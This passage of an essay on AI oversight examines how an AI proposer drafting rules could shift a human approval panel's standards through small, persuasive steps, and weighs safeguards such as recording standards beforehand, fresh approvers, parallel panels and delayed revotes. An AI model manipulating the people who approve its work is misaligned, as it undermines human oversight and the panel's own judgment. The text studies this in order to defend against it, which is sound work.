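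Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and separates the good from the bad by whether people endorse them on reflection. This test is sensible for someone who takes up painting after an injury ends her running. It is less helpful when the AI drafting the proposals may also have shaped the standards people use when they reflect.

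Nora Ammann applies the question to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She suggests judging a change by how far people determine it themselves, whatever values they end up with. For example, two people could both come to accept the override clause, one after seeking out former patients on both sides of the question and the other after a system had quietly filtered what she read.

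Self-determination is a matter of degree and doesn't settle every case. A panel might freely agree to a long course of AI tutoring that leaves it unable to take its original view seriously. Some people also think that deep values never change, and that only views about how to realise them do. On this account, the panel always wanted users to have lives they would be glad of, and it moved from 0 to 8 because it learned about crises. The move would then be ordinary learning, provided the information was true and actually caused it.

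### Learning from a good draft

One objection to guarding a panel's standards is that changing them can be the most useful thing a draft does. For example, a panel member may revise her whole view of protective assistants when a draft describes a patient who wants no more treatment, a case she had never considered. Under a rule that approvers must end with the standards they began with, this would be a failure. The rule would also repeat the mistake of initial reward by making permanent whatever the panel happened to think on the first day.

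A developer needs a way to tell whether approvers are being taught or led. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a useful condition on advice from a fully informed self. The advice must be justifiable to the actual person, at least in the sense that someone she reasonably trusts could see the justification. His example is an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. That self thinks the actual person should convert too, but it would be unreasonable for her to convert just because her informed self wants her to. Shemmer argues that a full-information theory of well-being conflicts with ordinary ideas of well-being even with this condition added, so the condition is more useful for checking influence than for defining what is good.

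For the override clause, members whose views had changed could write down why, without the proposer's help, and people who still held the original view would read their reasons. "I hadn't realised how often people in a crisis change their minds within a day" gives a reader at 0 something to check and weigh, unlike "A protective assistant now just feels right". The reasons need not convince everyone, since people can understand a justification and still disagree.

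Participants in the trolley experiment couldn't tell how much the advice had influenced them, so the written reasons may not be the real causes. To test a reason, the developer could withhold it from randomly chosen panels. If panels that never see the evidence about crises change their standards as much as those that do, something else is causing the change.

### Recording standards before the first draft

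The simplest safeguard is to record the panel's standards before drafting begins, for example by asking members what an assistant should do in 20 cases. The record reveals slow drift that no single vote would show. In the model, anyone could see from the record that the panel started at 0 and that the draft at 10 is ten points away. A developer could also require an explanation, or a vote by new people, each time the standard had moved 2 points, which would take the proposer in the model ten drafts.

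Asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute for asking them beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their original opinion only after the writing task, and the assistant had shifted those answers by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for current opinions. Comparing the recalled opinions with the current ones would reveal only about a third of the change.

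The researchers waited because stating an opinion beforehand can commit people to it. A recorded standard could make panel members defend their first answers against good arguments. The developer could instead question a random sample of people who won't vote, drawn from the same population. This would show where the group started, which is enough to detect drift even if each member's starting position is unknown.

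A record doesn't determine which standard should apply. If members started at 0 and now sincerely want 5, the gap is only a reason to examine how it arose. The record is also open to outside influence, since people may have formed their views in earlier conversations with AI systems, and the choice of the 20 cases can frame the issue.

### Fresh approvers and parallel panels

A developer could give the final vote to people who have seen none of the earlier drafts. In the model, a new panel is still at 0 and refuses the draft at 10, however many drafts the old panel has accepted. This breaks the sequence of small steps but doesn't protect against a single very persuasive explanation. In the trolley experiment, one short transcript reversed a majority.

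New approvers also lack whatever the old panel legitimately learned, so they may reject a good clause because they haven't seen the cases that persuaded the old panel. They could vote on the clause, read the old panel's written reasons and the strongest objections, and then vote again. A rise in approval would be encouraging, although the reasons could pass on an influence that the old panel never noticed.

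Over the years, it becomes harder to find approvers whose standards the drafts haven't already changed, because once the first 20 drafts are in force, new panel members will have been using assistants that follow them. They may have become used to assistants that query their decisions, and would then start at 4 instead of 0. Keeping some communities or products on the earlier rule would preserve a group for comparison.

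Parallel panels help test whether a panel's final view depends on which proposer it had. Suppose two panels both start with a standard of 5. One proposer places each draft 2 points above its panel's current standard, and the other places each draft 2 points below. After 15 accepted drafts, the panels' standards are 8 and 2, and each panel sincerely approves clauses that the other rejects. If both had been responding to the same facts, they should have ended closer together.

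Agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both proposers come from similar language models, they may share a leaning and move both panels the same way, as the base drafter centred on 10 does. The proposers should differ as much as possible, and at least one might be a group of people who oppose the clause. Both panels would also need equal time and equal access to facts.

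Small panels can't show modest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size Jakesch and colleagues found, a developer needs around 390 people in each group. With ten people per panel, differences in personality would hide a shift that small. The developer could run the comparison once on a large sample to learn how strongly its proposers shift people's standards, then rely on ordinary panels for individual clauses.

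### Voting again after a delay

If influence fades faster than understanding, a second vote a few months later should favour drafts that people approved for lasting reasons. At the average rate of forgetting in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a standard that had moved from 0 to 8 would fall back below 4 after three months and below 2 after six. The panel would then refuse the draft at 10 that it had accepted earlier.

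During the delay, members shouldn't see further drafts or discuss the clause with the proposer, since one new draft a day would be enough to keep the standard high. The clause shouldn't take effect during the delay either, because people's later approval might then show only that they had grown used to it.

The panel may also forget good reasons before the second vote, so an independent writer could first give it a short summary of the evidence on both sides, in a form that the proposer hasn't seen. If approval recovers after the summary, the panel had probably forgotten something relevant. If it stays low, the first vote probably depended on the proposer's presentation or on the drafts that led up to it. A six-month delay is practical for a document that a developer revises once a year, but a developer that changes its rules every few weeks would have to keep the old rule in force while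 it waits.
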